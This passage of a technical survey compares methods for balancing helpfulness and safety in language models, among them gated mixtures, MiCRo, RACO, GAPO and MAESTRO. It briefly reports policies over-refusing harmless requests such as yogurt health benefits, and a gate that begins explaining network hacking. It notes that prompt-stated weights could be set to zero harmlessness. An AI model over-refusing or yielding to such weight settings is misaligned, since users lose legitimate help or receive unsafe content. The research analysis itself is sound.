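F is the shared model's computation at that layer, and Δᵢ is the change that specialist i's adapter makes to it. The coefficients still sum to one, but the gate can set some to exactly zero. The gate has about a million parameters and runs separately for each token at each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. A 200-token response therefore uses 6,400 sets of coefficients.

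An evolutionary search trains the gates. For the task that balances helpfulness and safety, it works as follows:

1. The search starts with 20 gates that have random parameters.
2. It creates new gates by taking each parameter at random from one of two existing gates and adding noise to some of them.
3. It scores old and new gates on a fresh batch of 1,024 prompts, keeping a separate average for each reward.
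4. It discards any gate that another one beats on some reward and at least matches on the rest. From the others, it builds the next population by repeatedly adding the gate that most extends the range of tradeoffs covered.

After 30 rounds, the surviving gates form an approximate Pareto front. The system considers a user's preferences only at this point, when it picks the gate whose recorded scores fit them best.

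The table shows the weighted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over many sets of preferences. Higher is better.

| | Helpfulness and safety | Summaries | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Multiplying probabilities | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

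The gates beat both simpler ways of mixing on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the gates, because the system chose the best gate for each set of preferences, while the rewarded soup had to use coefficients equal to the preferences, even though Rame and colleagues' original method also allows a search for better ones.

Multi-objective RLHF is an unreliable measure of what full retraining can achieve on the first task. With all the weight on safety, the retrained policy was trained for the same objective as the safety specialist, yet it scored 0.65 and the specialist scored 0.96. One poor training run could explain this, since the experimenters ran multi-objective RLHF only once for each weighting.

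How much the separate coefficients at each layer contribute is also unclear. In one test on the helpfulness and safety task, a gate chose one set of coefficients per prompt and applied it at every layer. With Llama 2 7B, this lowered the average weighted reward from 0.776 to 0.750, about the same as an ordinary rewarded soup. With Qwen2-7B, the average fell only from 0.806 to 0.804.

### What users can still see

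Users can choose a gate by comparing recorded average scores for helpfulness and safety. These scores mean more to them than a coefficient, which gives the proportions in which a developer mixed two networks. If the developer publishes the scores, the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety is as visible as Rame and colleagues wanted.

It is much harder to see how the gate reaches those averages. A gate can score well for safety by being very cautious on a few kinds of prompt and careless on others. The medicine question is one prompt among thousands, so how a gate handles it has almost no effect on whether the search keeps that gate, and the published scores wouldn't show how it was handled.

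For each prompt, the paper shows sample responses from the most helpful gate, the safest gate and a balanced one. Gate 4 is the balanced choice for a question about hiding a body, the most helpful for one about drug testing, and the safest for one about burglary. If the numbering is the same throughout, where a gate falls between helpfulness and safety depends heavily on the prompt. The samples therefore don't show what a user who picked one gate would get across all three prompts.

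The choice of gate can also make the system unsafe. When asked how to hack a computer network, the system began to explain how under the most helpful gate. Under the balanced gate, it refused and suggested legitimate ways to learn about security, and under the safest gate, it refused without further help. The paper warns that anyone with the specialists and the finished gates could easily select an unsafe configuration, and it recommends treating the system as a research tool.

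A developer could log the coefficients, but thousands of numbers per response are hard to interpret. A coefficient of 0.6 on the safety specialist at layer 12 doesn't mean that safety has a 60% weight in the response. The gate that sets its coefficients once per prompt would be much easier to inspect. A reviewer might see in the log that the medicine question got 0.7 of the safety specialist and a recipe got 0.1, and could look for prompts where the mixture seems wrong. With Qwen2-7B, using this gate would have barely lowered the measured reward.

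## Inferring groups of preferences and weighting them by context: MiCRo

The user of a rewarded soup can only adjust the balance between criteria that someone has already named. Most preference data has no named criteria and records only which of two responses somebody preferred, not who they were or why they preferred it. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the different patterns of preference hidden in such data and then weight them to suit the user's context.

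### Stage one: fitting the groups

MiCRo assumes that each comparison came from one of K hidden groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward model r. It averages the groups' predictions, using weights f that depend on the prompt x and sum to one. Wang, Mu and colleagues later adopted the same formula for their reward experts. Training minimizes

loss = −log( Σₖ fₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(chosen) − rₖ(rejected)) ) + 0.5 · Σₖ fₖ(x) log fₖ(x)

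The last term is lowest when all the weights are equal, which keeps one group from getting nearly all the weight. A group here is a pattern in the comparisons, not necessarily a set of people. The same person could follow one pattern for recipes and another for medicines.

The method needs little compute because a 3-billion-parameter reward model supplies the features and stays frozen. Each group has a single linear layer, or head, on top of that model, and a small gate sets how much weight each head gets.

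### Stage two: learning the weights from context

A much smaller dataset adds a context to each comparison, such as a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. MiCRo freezes the heads and retrains only the gate, using the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for weighting advisers by their track record. For each example it computes a target weight for every group:

target weight of group k ∝ current weight of group k · pₖ^(1/τ)

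Here pₖ is the probability that head k gave to the choice the user made. The gate then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and the context.

With τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the target is the probability that the choice came from group k. But Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which raises pₖ to the power of 1,000 or 10,000. If one head gives the user's choice a probability of 95% and another gives it 94%, the target favors the first by roughly 40,000 to 1 when τ is 0.001 and the current weights are equal. In effect, the gate learns to predict which head will fit best, so its weights aren't estimates of which group a user belongs to.

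### Two groups and the medicine question

Suppose 60% of comparisons on the medicine question come from a group that prefers the full answer A, and 40% from a group that prefers the cautious answer B. Each group's head scores that group's preferred answer three points higher, so it predicts the group's choice 95% of the time. The context weights below are invented.

| | Weight on the first group | Predicted preference for A | Winner |
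|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | – | 59% | A |
| Fixed mixture | 60% | 59% | A |
| Context: a nurse who wants full detail | 90% | 86% | A |
| Context: a parent who asks for caution | 10% | 14% | B |

The single model puts A ahead by 0.37 points, as if everyone slightly preferred it. The fixed mixture includes a head that represents the minority accurately, but it still puts A ahead. The winner changes only when context changes the weights, and a user who gives no context gets the majority's answer.

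A single model can match the 59% on this pair, but it can't match the percentages for several pairs at once. Suppose both groups score the balanced answer C halfway between A and B. Then 56% prefer A to C and 56% prefer C to B. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and B is the sum of the gaps between A and C and between C and B, so a model that fits those two figures predicts that 63% prefer A to B. Shen and colleagues prove that a single model has some error of this kind however much data it is trained on, and that the minimum error grows as the groups' scores move apart.

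If a developer averages the heads' scores to train a policy, instead of averaging their predictions, a different response can win, as with Wang, Mu and colleagues' experts.

### How accurate it is

Shen and colleagues built two of their three main training sets from responses already rated on several criteria. They used five criteria from HelpSteer2 and nine from RPR, the dataset in which the preferred response reverses with the criterion. They made a separate comparison for each criterion, dropped pairs on which all the criteria agreed, and mixed the rest together, which gave 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. Stage one therefore received no criterion labels on these two sets, but the disagreements it had to find came from predefined criteria.

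For stage two, they used 50 examples per criterion and described the criterion in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy across criteria, in percent. The last column shows results after training on the third set, preference-700K, which is a large pool of ordinary comparisons.

| | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RPR, after training on preference-700K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
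| Best head of an ordinary ensemble | 74.4 | 76.3 | 80.1 |
| Fixed mixture | 76.0 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| ArmoRM | 71.1 | 84.0 | – |
| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

Most of MiCRo's 16-point lead over the single model on RPR comes from the damage that RPR's contradictory comparisons did to the single model. A single model trained on preference-700K instead scored 80.0% on the same test, and MiCRo's lead with that training data was one point. The mixture therefore helps a lot when the training data consists of conflicts, but only a little when the data is an ordinary pool of preferences.

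Putting the criterion in the prompt probably matters more than the mixture, because any reward model can then use it. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues also trained a single reward model on preference-700K with the same frozen features, but they appear to have tested it without stating the criterion. It scored 45% on seven of the RPR criteria, while Shen and colleagues' single model averaged 79% on the same seven.

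Shen and colleagues also trained a version on HelpSteer2 and a safety dataset, and tested it on the first RewardBench. The average rose from 87.4% to 88.7%, mostly because of gains on the trick questions, while safety accuracy stayed at about 91%.

### What the groups turn out to be

Shen and colleagues don't name the groups. They report how often each head agrees with each criterion, which gives a fair idea of what the heads learned. Three of the ten heads trained on RPR show the pattern (in percent):

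| | Factual accuracy | Scientific rigor | Clarity | Linguistic creativity | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 96 | 95 | 100 | 28 | 35 |
| Head 8 | 31 | 21 | 28 | 95 | 95 |
| Head 9 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 65 | 94 |

Two other heads resemble head 4 and five resemble head 8, so the ten heads form roughly two groups, one factual and one creative, with one head in between. Picking the best head for each criterion in hindsight gives 92.1%, ten points more than the gate achieved, so the heads contain useful distinctions that the gate often fails to use.

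The designer has to choose the number of groups. On RPR, five heads were too few to capture the range of preferences, which Shen and colleagues could see because they had test labels for every criterion. A developer whose comparisons lack such labels wouldn't have that check. Extra heads did little harm in stage one but made the gate harder to train, and Shen and colleagues suggest removing heads whose predictions nearly duplicate another's.

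The MiCRo paper also doesn't test whether stage one would produce the same groups if it started again from different random values. The paper runs stage two five times, but only to measure how accuracy depends on the number of examples with context.

Wang, Mu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained MiCRo three times on SHP and counted how many of the dataset's four subject areas matched at least one head, judging each head by the prompts on which it had the most weight. The average was 42%, or five matches out of a possible twelve, so the number of matches must have varied between runs. The gate's weights were almost exactly equal, as the penalty in stage one encourages, so tiny differences would have determined which prompts were used to judge each head. The result is inconclusive because a mixture could separate cautious labelers from the others without separating cooking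 from physics.

Even a stable group might not correspond to a true dimension of preference. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues warn that a coherent description of an expert doesn't prove that the expert captures one, since nobody knows the true structure of the data.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A 60–40 split on the medicine question has at least three explanations. People might be firmly divided into two groups, everyone might waver, or many might think the responses equally good and pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices on a question can't distinguish between these explanations, no matter how many choices are collected.

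Asking the same person twice helps separate lasting disagreement from random variation in people's answers. If 60% of people always prefer one response and 40% always prefer the other, two different people disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but a person asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone instead chooses independently each time, with a 60% chance of picking the first response, both rates of disagreement are 48%. In general, the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. Letting people answer "no preference" reveals ties. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data, but the derivation is simple and the extra labels would be easy to collect.

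Their theorem treats each question separately, whereas MiCRo looks for patterns across thousands of prompts, which may help but isn't always enough to recover the groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people hold one set of values and the other half hold exactly the opposite. If each person makes one comparison, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Under mild conditions, the groups can be recovered if each person instead picks the best of three responses.

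Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method that tracks who made each comparison and combines the evidence from all of a person's choices. In the medicine example, one choice of B favors the cautious group by 20 to 1, and three similar choices favor it by about 8,000 to 1. MiCRo can't combine evidence this way because its data doesn't record who chose what.

### The same mixture inside the policy

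*Mix- and MoE-DPO* puts the mixture into the policy as well. The policy is a weighted sum of expert policies, π(y) = w₁π₁(y) + … + w_Kπ_K(y), and the same weights apply to the experts' rewards. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each comparison, it estimates how likely each expert is to be responsible, by multiplying the expert's current weight by the probability it gives to the observed choice. This is MiCRo's update with τ = 1.
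2. It trains each expert with a version of the DPO loss that counts a comparison in proportion to that expert's responsibility, and updates the weights to match the responsibilities.

Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO uses a gate to set the weights based on the prompt. The gate could also take information about the user as input.

Mixing policies treats the minority differently from mixing rewards. Suppose one expert always gives A and the other always gives B. With weights of 60% and 40%, the mixed policy gives B to a random 40% of users who ask the medicine question. A policy trained to maximize MiCRo's combined preference would lean towards A for everyone who states no context. The mixed policy gives B its proportional share, but it often gives users the answer they didn't want.

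The experiments, which use GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write reviews, are small and barely test conflicting preferences. Mix-DPO trained three experts on comparisons of film reviews by sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Compared with ordinary DPO, the mixture raised the sentiment score from 0.610 to 0.654 and the grammar score from 0.216 to 0.241, but lowered informativeness from 0.363 to 0.326. The experts hardly specialized, as their average responsibilities for the three kinds of comparison only moved from 0.33 each to 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. MoE-DPO improved sentiment on both film and book reviews, but the goal was a positive review in both cases, so this experiment did not test the gate on competing values.

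### Stated contexts and the default

MiCRo's best feature is that it can serve people whose minority preferences a pooled model would override. The parent who asks for caution gets B even though most labelers prefer A, and no one had to define caution as a criterion beforehand. A small organization could also collect fifty examples per context.

However, Shen and colleagues used descriptions of criteria as the contexts in their tests, and real users rarely state their preferences so explicitly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave implicit signals, such as earlier conversations, to future work. When Wang, Mu and colleagues adapted MiCRo to individual users in the PersonalLLM benchmark, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while their version with more distinct experts gained 2.5 points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that leading reward models perform poorly on individual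 preferences.

MiCRo's default for users who state no context is hard to defend because it results from technical choices rather than a decision to favor creativity over accuracy. If the gate weights all ten RPR heads about equally, the six creative heads outweigh the three factual ones. The training data had a similar imbalance, with 3,318 comparisons based on creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity or humor, and 2,017 based on clarity, rigor or factual accuracy.

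Developers can choose the default openly instead. Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy for users of unknown type that minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with a policy trained only for it. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for maximizing the average reward across users, but prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal this average. Recording even one more comparison by the same person makes a better approximation possible. The two rules can lead to different policies, and choosing between them is a value judgment, but a developer can state that judgment and users can object to it.

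Context is also a weak basis for decisions about safety, because anyone can claim to be a nurse. Shen and colleagues warn that unsupervised heads may learn harmful preferences, and a stated context could give such a head most of the weight. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping safety out of the mixture and applying a separate limit, like Llama 2's threshold, regardless of what the user claims. The groups would determine how detailed or cautious an answer is within that limit.

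## Training to weights that someone has stated: RACO and MAESTRO

MiCRo learns its weights from examples of what users chose in a given context. Other methods let someone state the weights, such as 80% for helpfulness and 20% for safety, and try to train a policy that reflects them. The obvious approach, multiplying each objective's training signal by its weight and adding the results, can make the objective with the smaller weight worse even when both could have improved.

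### When two gradients conflict

A policy with only two parameters might have a gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, of (2, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. Raising the first parameter would then improve helpfulness but reduce safety, while raising the second would improve both.

A small step changes an objective roughly in proportion to the dot product of the step and that objective's gradient. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching numbers, so for the two gradients it is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Because this is negative, following either gradient alone makes the other objective worse, which is called a gradient conflict.

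| Step | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum at 0.8 and 0.2: (1.4, 1) | +3.8 | −0.4 |
| Second parameter only: (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted sum with a correction: (0.91, 1.49) | +3.3 | +0.6 |

The weighted sum harms safety, although a small correction would have let both objectives improve.

A gradient conflict is a conflict over how to change the policy's parameters at one moment of training, averaged over a batch of prompts, so it can arise without a value conflict. If learning to write fuller recipes also makes the policy more forthcoming about weapons, the gradients can conflict even though neither the recipe prompt nor the weapons prompt involves a hard choice.

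### How RACO corrects the step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, introduced a method called RACO that makes this kind of correction. It uses no reward models. Each objective has its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, and someone states a weight for each objective before training. Each step of training works as follows:

1. RACO computes the gradient of each objective's loss and adds them up using the stated weights.
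2. It looks at all steps close to this weighted sum and finds the one whose smallest improvement across the objectives is as large as possible. "Close" means within c times the weighted sum's length, where c is a setting below 1. The difference from the weighted sum is the correction, which is a mixture of the objectives' gradients.
3. It cuts each objective's share of that mixture to at most its stated weight, rescales the correction to its original length and updates the policy.

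The first two parts come from CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. With c = 0.4, they produce the corrected step in the table above. Chen and colleagues added the third part, called clipping, because CAGrad protects whichever objective is improving least, regardless of that objective's weight.

The paper illustrates the problem with two prompts on which two objectives, weighted 5% and 95%, prefer opposite responses. CAGrad gives the 5% objective 69% of the correction, and clipping cuts that to 5%. The table shows the losses after 100 steps (lower is better).

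| | Objective with 5% weight | Objective with 95% weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, no correction | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO follows the stated weights better than CAGrad does, but the plain weighted sum follows them best. Its weighted loss of 0.20 is about the lowest any policy could reach here. RACO was ahead after the first step but then fell behind. When the labels are completely opposed, no shared improvement exists, so the correction only slows the approach to the stated tradeoff.

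Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, RACO can only settle where the weighted loss is flat. There, no small change to the policy improves every objective at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto front, since a larger change might still improve them all. The proof also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, but in practice RACO uses small batches. Training on the plain weighted sum stops at flat points of the same loss, so the guarantee doesn't show that RACO reaches a better point. However, a large network has many flat points, and the path training takes can affect which one it reaches.

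Training on pairs also changes the effect of a weight. When two objectives disagree on a pair, the weighted DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the weight on the first objective, where m is DPO's margin. On the medicine question, the policy therefore moves toward the full answer A and away from the cautious answer B whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5. A weighted sum of scores also counts the size of each lead, so A needed a helpfulness weight above 0.6. A stated weight of 0.55 on helpfulness would favor A in RACO and B in a system that adds up rewards.

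### What RACO achieved

The first test used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, people had judged the longer summary better. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with the plain weighted sum and with AMoPO, an earlier method that also trains on weighted preference losses. When the weights were unequal, the other two methods generally improved the favored objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both.

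RACO's overall improvement is good, but it must have come from the pairs on which quality and conciseness didn't conflict, so it doesn't mean that RACO resolved the conflicts. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly the policy favors the summary that each objective prefers, from 0 to 1. When the objectives prefer opposite summaries, the two scores always add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. RACO seems to be better at finding ways to improve one objective without worsening the other, which is useful whatever the weights are.

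The second test measured the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the same two alternatives. RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and between 47% and 71% with equal weights. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, one result was as low as 43%. All the published percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, where a win rate between about 39% and 61% could be due to chance.

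GPT-5.1 also had instructions to put harmlessness first, regardless of the stated weights. The win rates therefore measure how good the responses were by one fixed standard, and are weak evidence of whether the policy followed the weights. One published example is better evidence. When a user asked for an explicit sex scene, the policy trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness refused in one sentence, while the policy trained with equal weights refused and offered to write a romantic scene instead.

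Engineers can also influence the tradeoff somewhat by changing the setting c. With the stated weights unchanged, a larger c slightly improved the summaries' quality but made them longer. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model.

### The counterpart with reward models

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to reinforcement learning with reward models. The basic method, GAPO, takes no weights and is designed to find a step that improves every objective. It first rescales the gradients by their lengths, so that an objective with little room left to improve doesn't limit progress on the others.

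On prompts from a safety dataset, 84% of the responses from a Mistral model trained with GAPO were harmless, compared with 68% for one trained with the constrained method from *Safe RLHF*. GAPO's helpfulness score was also higher, at 7.5 against 5.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the constraint, so the penalty on harm shrank quickly and safety stopped improving.

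A second version, P-GAPO, accepts stated weights. It scales every gradient to the same length and takes the weighted sum, so an objective with a long gradient doesn't get more influence than its weight implies. P-GAPO mostly did better than training on a weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. At such uneven weights, ignoring the minor objective may be close to what the user asked for.

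### MAESTRO's adversary

RACO and P-GAPO need a new training run for each set of weights, while rewarded soups let the weights be chosen after training but rely on averaging. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, October 2026) introduced MAESTRO, which trains a single policy to follow weights written in the prompt. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short definition of each objective. PPO then trains the policy on the weighted sum of the two reward models' scores.

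The developer has to decide which weights to practice on. Lee and colleagues found that practicing mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but almost eliminated the range of tradeoffs between humor and helpfulness. Practicing mostly on extreme weights worked better for that pair. MAESTRO therefore has an adversary that changes the mixture during training:

1. The adversary starts with every set of weights equally likely. It draws weights for eight prompts, and the policy responds.
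2. It ranks the responses on each objective, which prevents the reward model with the widest scale from dominating, and combines the ranks using the drawn weights.
3. It shifts its distribution toward weights for which the combined result was poor.
4. The policy trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

The adversary always spreads its choice over more than one set of weights. If it picked only the worst set, the policy would gain nothing from improving under the others, and the target could change abruptly.

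The table gives results for harmlessness against helpfulness, with Llama 2 7B as the base model. Hypervolume is the area that a front covers above a fixed low point, so higher is better. The third column gives each method's lowest weighted reward across the tested weights. Panacea also trains one policy for all weights, but it draws its training weights from a fixed distribution.

| | Hypervolume | Reward at worst-served weights | GPU-hours |
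|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.8 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

These are averages over five seeds, and MAESTRO's leads are much larger than the variation between seeds. Training a separate policy for each of 11 sets of weights took 102 GPU-hours and did not produce a better front. The policy's responses also change sensibly with the weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it lists some with 100% of the weight on helpfulness, adds advice about licenses and local laws at equal weights, and refuses with 100% on harmlessness.

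One weakness of the design is that the adversary picks weights where the reward is low, even if the policy can't improve there. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers to the medicine question. A perfect policy would get a reward of 0.9 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.66 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6. The adversary would tend to keep choosing helpfulness weights near 0.6, even when the policy had nothing left to learn there. Comparing each reward with the best one attainable at those weights could avoid this, but estimating the best reward would take extra training runs.

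The effect of a stated weight also depends on the reward model it applies to. On one dataset, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded those refusals, while another harmlessness model penalized them. A user who asked for a high weight on harmlessness also got the flaws of the model used to measure it.

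### Measuring conflict before training

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the objectives conflicted. They took responses from a model trained on neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated reward models would agree half the time.

| Task | Objectives | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (two datasets) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26% |
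| Assistant (two datasets) | Humor and helpfulness | 36–38% |
| Summaries | Quality and faithfulness | 44% |

The assistant objectives conflict, whereas the two summary objectives are nearly independent, so a policy can often improve both. MAESTRO's advantage disappeared on the summaries, where its hypervolume was 1.48 and Bone Soups' was 1.47. With a different quality model that also agreed with the faithfulness model 44% of the time, MAESTRO gave almost identical summaries whatever the weights. Even separate policies for each set of weights differed only slightly.

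A developer could run this check with little effort before building a system for handling tradeoffs. But low agreement doesn't prove that values conflict, because a reward model that rewards needless refusals also lowers agreement.

High agreement isn't fully reliable either. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested two similar measurements on seven pairs of objectives. On data rated by people, the measurements mostly predicted what happened in training. For example, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and both improved at every weight. On data rated by GPT-4, helpfulness correlated strongly with truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, yet training made the other objective worse in every case. Much of the apparent conflict came from the trained models' long, repetitive responses, which lowered their scores. Controlling the repetition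 raised the scores on both objectives.

### What a policy learns from conflicting pairs

Some developers treat pairs on which the objectives disagree as noise and remove them. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (November 2026), Vu, Nguyen and colleagues tested what is lost by doing this. Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which labels to pay for, where each label covers one pair of responses and one objective. It favors requests where it expects the objective to disagree with the policy's current preference and the label to add new information. It then trains the policy using RACO's update with equal weights.

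Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with a version that skipped every conflicting pair and used the same budget on other pairs. Skipping the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The drop was largest for two of the models on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and small on the other two datasets. The same reward models supplied the labels and the final scores, so people might not notice the difference.

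OGC-DPO has no rule that favors conflicting pairs, but they made up 29% to 80% of the pairs it chose, depending on the dataset and the round. This is because the policy cannot match both objectives on such a pair, so there is always something left to learn from it. For example, if the first response is preferred with a probability of 80% for helpfulness and 20% for safety, the policy's own preference must differ from one of these by at least 30 percentage points.

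The policy can learn something valuable from a pair of responses on which the reward models conflict. In one example, a user wants help with a phishing website. One response only refuses, while the other refuses and offers guidance on collecting data legitimately. The second scores 17 points higher for helpfulness and 6 points lower for harmlessness, so a filter would remove the pair, and the policy wouldn't learn from it that a refusal can still be useful. Other conflicts teach the policy almost nothing. In one, two nearly identical refusals to reveal a senator's home address got slightly different scores, with one rated higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. It would make more sense to filter out only conflicts like that one.

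Removing all the conflicts also defeats the purpose of stating weights. If both objectives prefer the same response, their losses on that pair are identical, so the weighted sum is the same whether helpfulness has a weight of 0.1 or 0.9. On the medicine question, the objectives disagree on every pair among A, B and the balanced answer C. After filtering, the policy could still learn to prefer C to the dangerous answer D, but the stated weights would not directly influence its choice among A, B and C.

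### An outcome that no weights can pick

Even a policy that follows its weights perfectly may miss a compromise that people would want. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, scored on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third outcome never wins, even though it is on the Pareto front. A rule that picks the outcome with the highest worst score would choose the third, because the worst scores are 0, 0 and 0.4.

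The same could happen with the medicine question. C won at many weights because it scored 0.8 on both criteria. If it had scored 0.6 on both, it would have lost to A or B at every weight, although many people would still prefer it to either extreme.

Geometrically, maximizing a weighted sum means moving a straight line outward and stopping at the last point of the front it touches. The line never stops where the front curves inward (is non-convex). *Which Preferences to Train On?* acknowledges this limit for MAESTRO, and it also applies to a plain weighted sum of rewards.

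A worst-score rule can still use stated weights. The weighted Tchebycheff rule measures how far each outcome falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and picks the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (1, 1), it picks the third outcome when the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and 0.625.

How much this matters depends on whether one judges a policy by single responses or by averages. A policy that picks (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, weighted sums can reach the whole front if policies can mix responses like this, with the usual KL penalty. But each user gets only one response, so half of them would get an answer that scores zero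 for safety, despite the good average.

Worst-score rules are also harder to use in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in simple test environments, such a rule found some but not all of the outcomes that weighted sums missed. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways nonlinear rules failed with PPO. Worst-score rules also sometimes offer little benefit. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the Tchebycheff rule to improve the software around AI agents, and on one benchmark a single version was best on both objectives.

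### Who states the weights

These methods make progress on reaching a stated tradeoff, but it is hard to verify that they have reached it. Li and colleagues point out that no widely used test measures whether responses reflect the stated weights. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results, so moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 may change almost nothing or a great deal. They suggest letting people state a position along the front instead, such as halfway between the safest and the most helpful policy, and then finding the weight that produces it.

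In the experiments, the researchers chose the weights, usually evenly spaced values meant to trace the Pareto front. In a product, the developer could fix the weights or let each user choose them. If a group has to share one policy, its members' weights also have to be combined, for example by a vote.

With MAESTRO, anyone who can write the start of the prompt can ask for 0% harmlessness, so it is especially important to settle who may choose the weights. Chen and colleagues trained a separate policy for each set of weights and released only the policies that their tests found safe. A developer can't do that with MAESTRO because one policy contains every tradeoff. The developer would instead have to control the part of the prompt that states the weights and set a minimum for harmlessness.

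## Letting the criteria vote: Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments

Most of the weights discussed so far multiply scores, so their effect depends on the scale of those scores. With equal weights on the medicine question, the cautious answer B beats the full answer A by 0.70 to 0.60. If a developer halved every safety score, A would win by 0.525 to 0.475, even though the safety model would still rank the responses in the same order.

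### Why the scores share no unit

A Bradley-Terry score has a unit of sorts, because a one-point lead means labelers would prefer that response 73% of the time. But the lead measures how reliably labelers agree, not how much is at stake. A response will have a large lead if almost all labelers notice that it includes a mildly useful warning, but only a small one if most of them miss a lethal dosing error in the other response.

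Reward models often don't need even this unit. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. The right order is enough to choose the best response with one reward model, but when two models' scores are added, the winner also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

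DeepSeek-R1's training avoided most of this problem because the same grader scored every response in a group. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that if a developer adds several rewards before dividing by the spread of the total, a reward with a large scale can dominate the divisor.

### Three rules for moral uncertainty

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which ethical theory is right. In utilitarian theories, whether an act is right depends on how much well-being or harm results, while in deontological theories it depends on rules, such as a ban on causing harm. There is no obvious common scale for comparing how wrong an act is under each theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) turned philosophers' proposals into training methods and tested them in small grid worlds.

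Each theory scores the agent's acts and has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in that theory. The credences sum to one and work much like tradeoff weights, though a developer who weights helpfulness at 60% doesn't usually think there is a 60% chance that only helpfulness matters.

In the simplest grid world, a runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X is between 1 and 10. The agent can divert it toward one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

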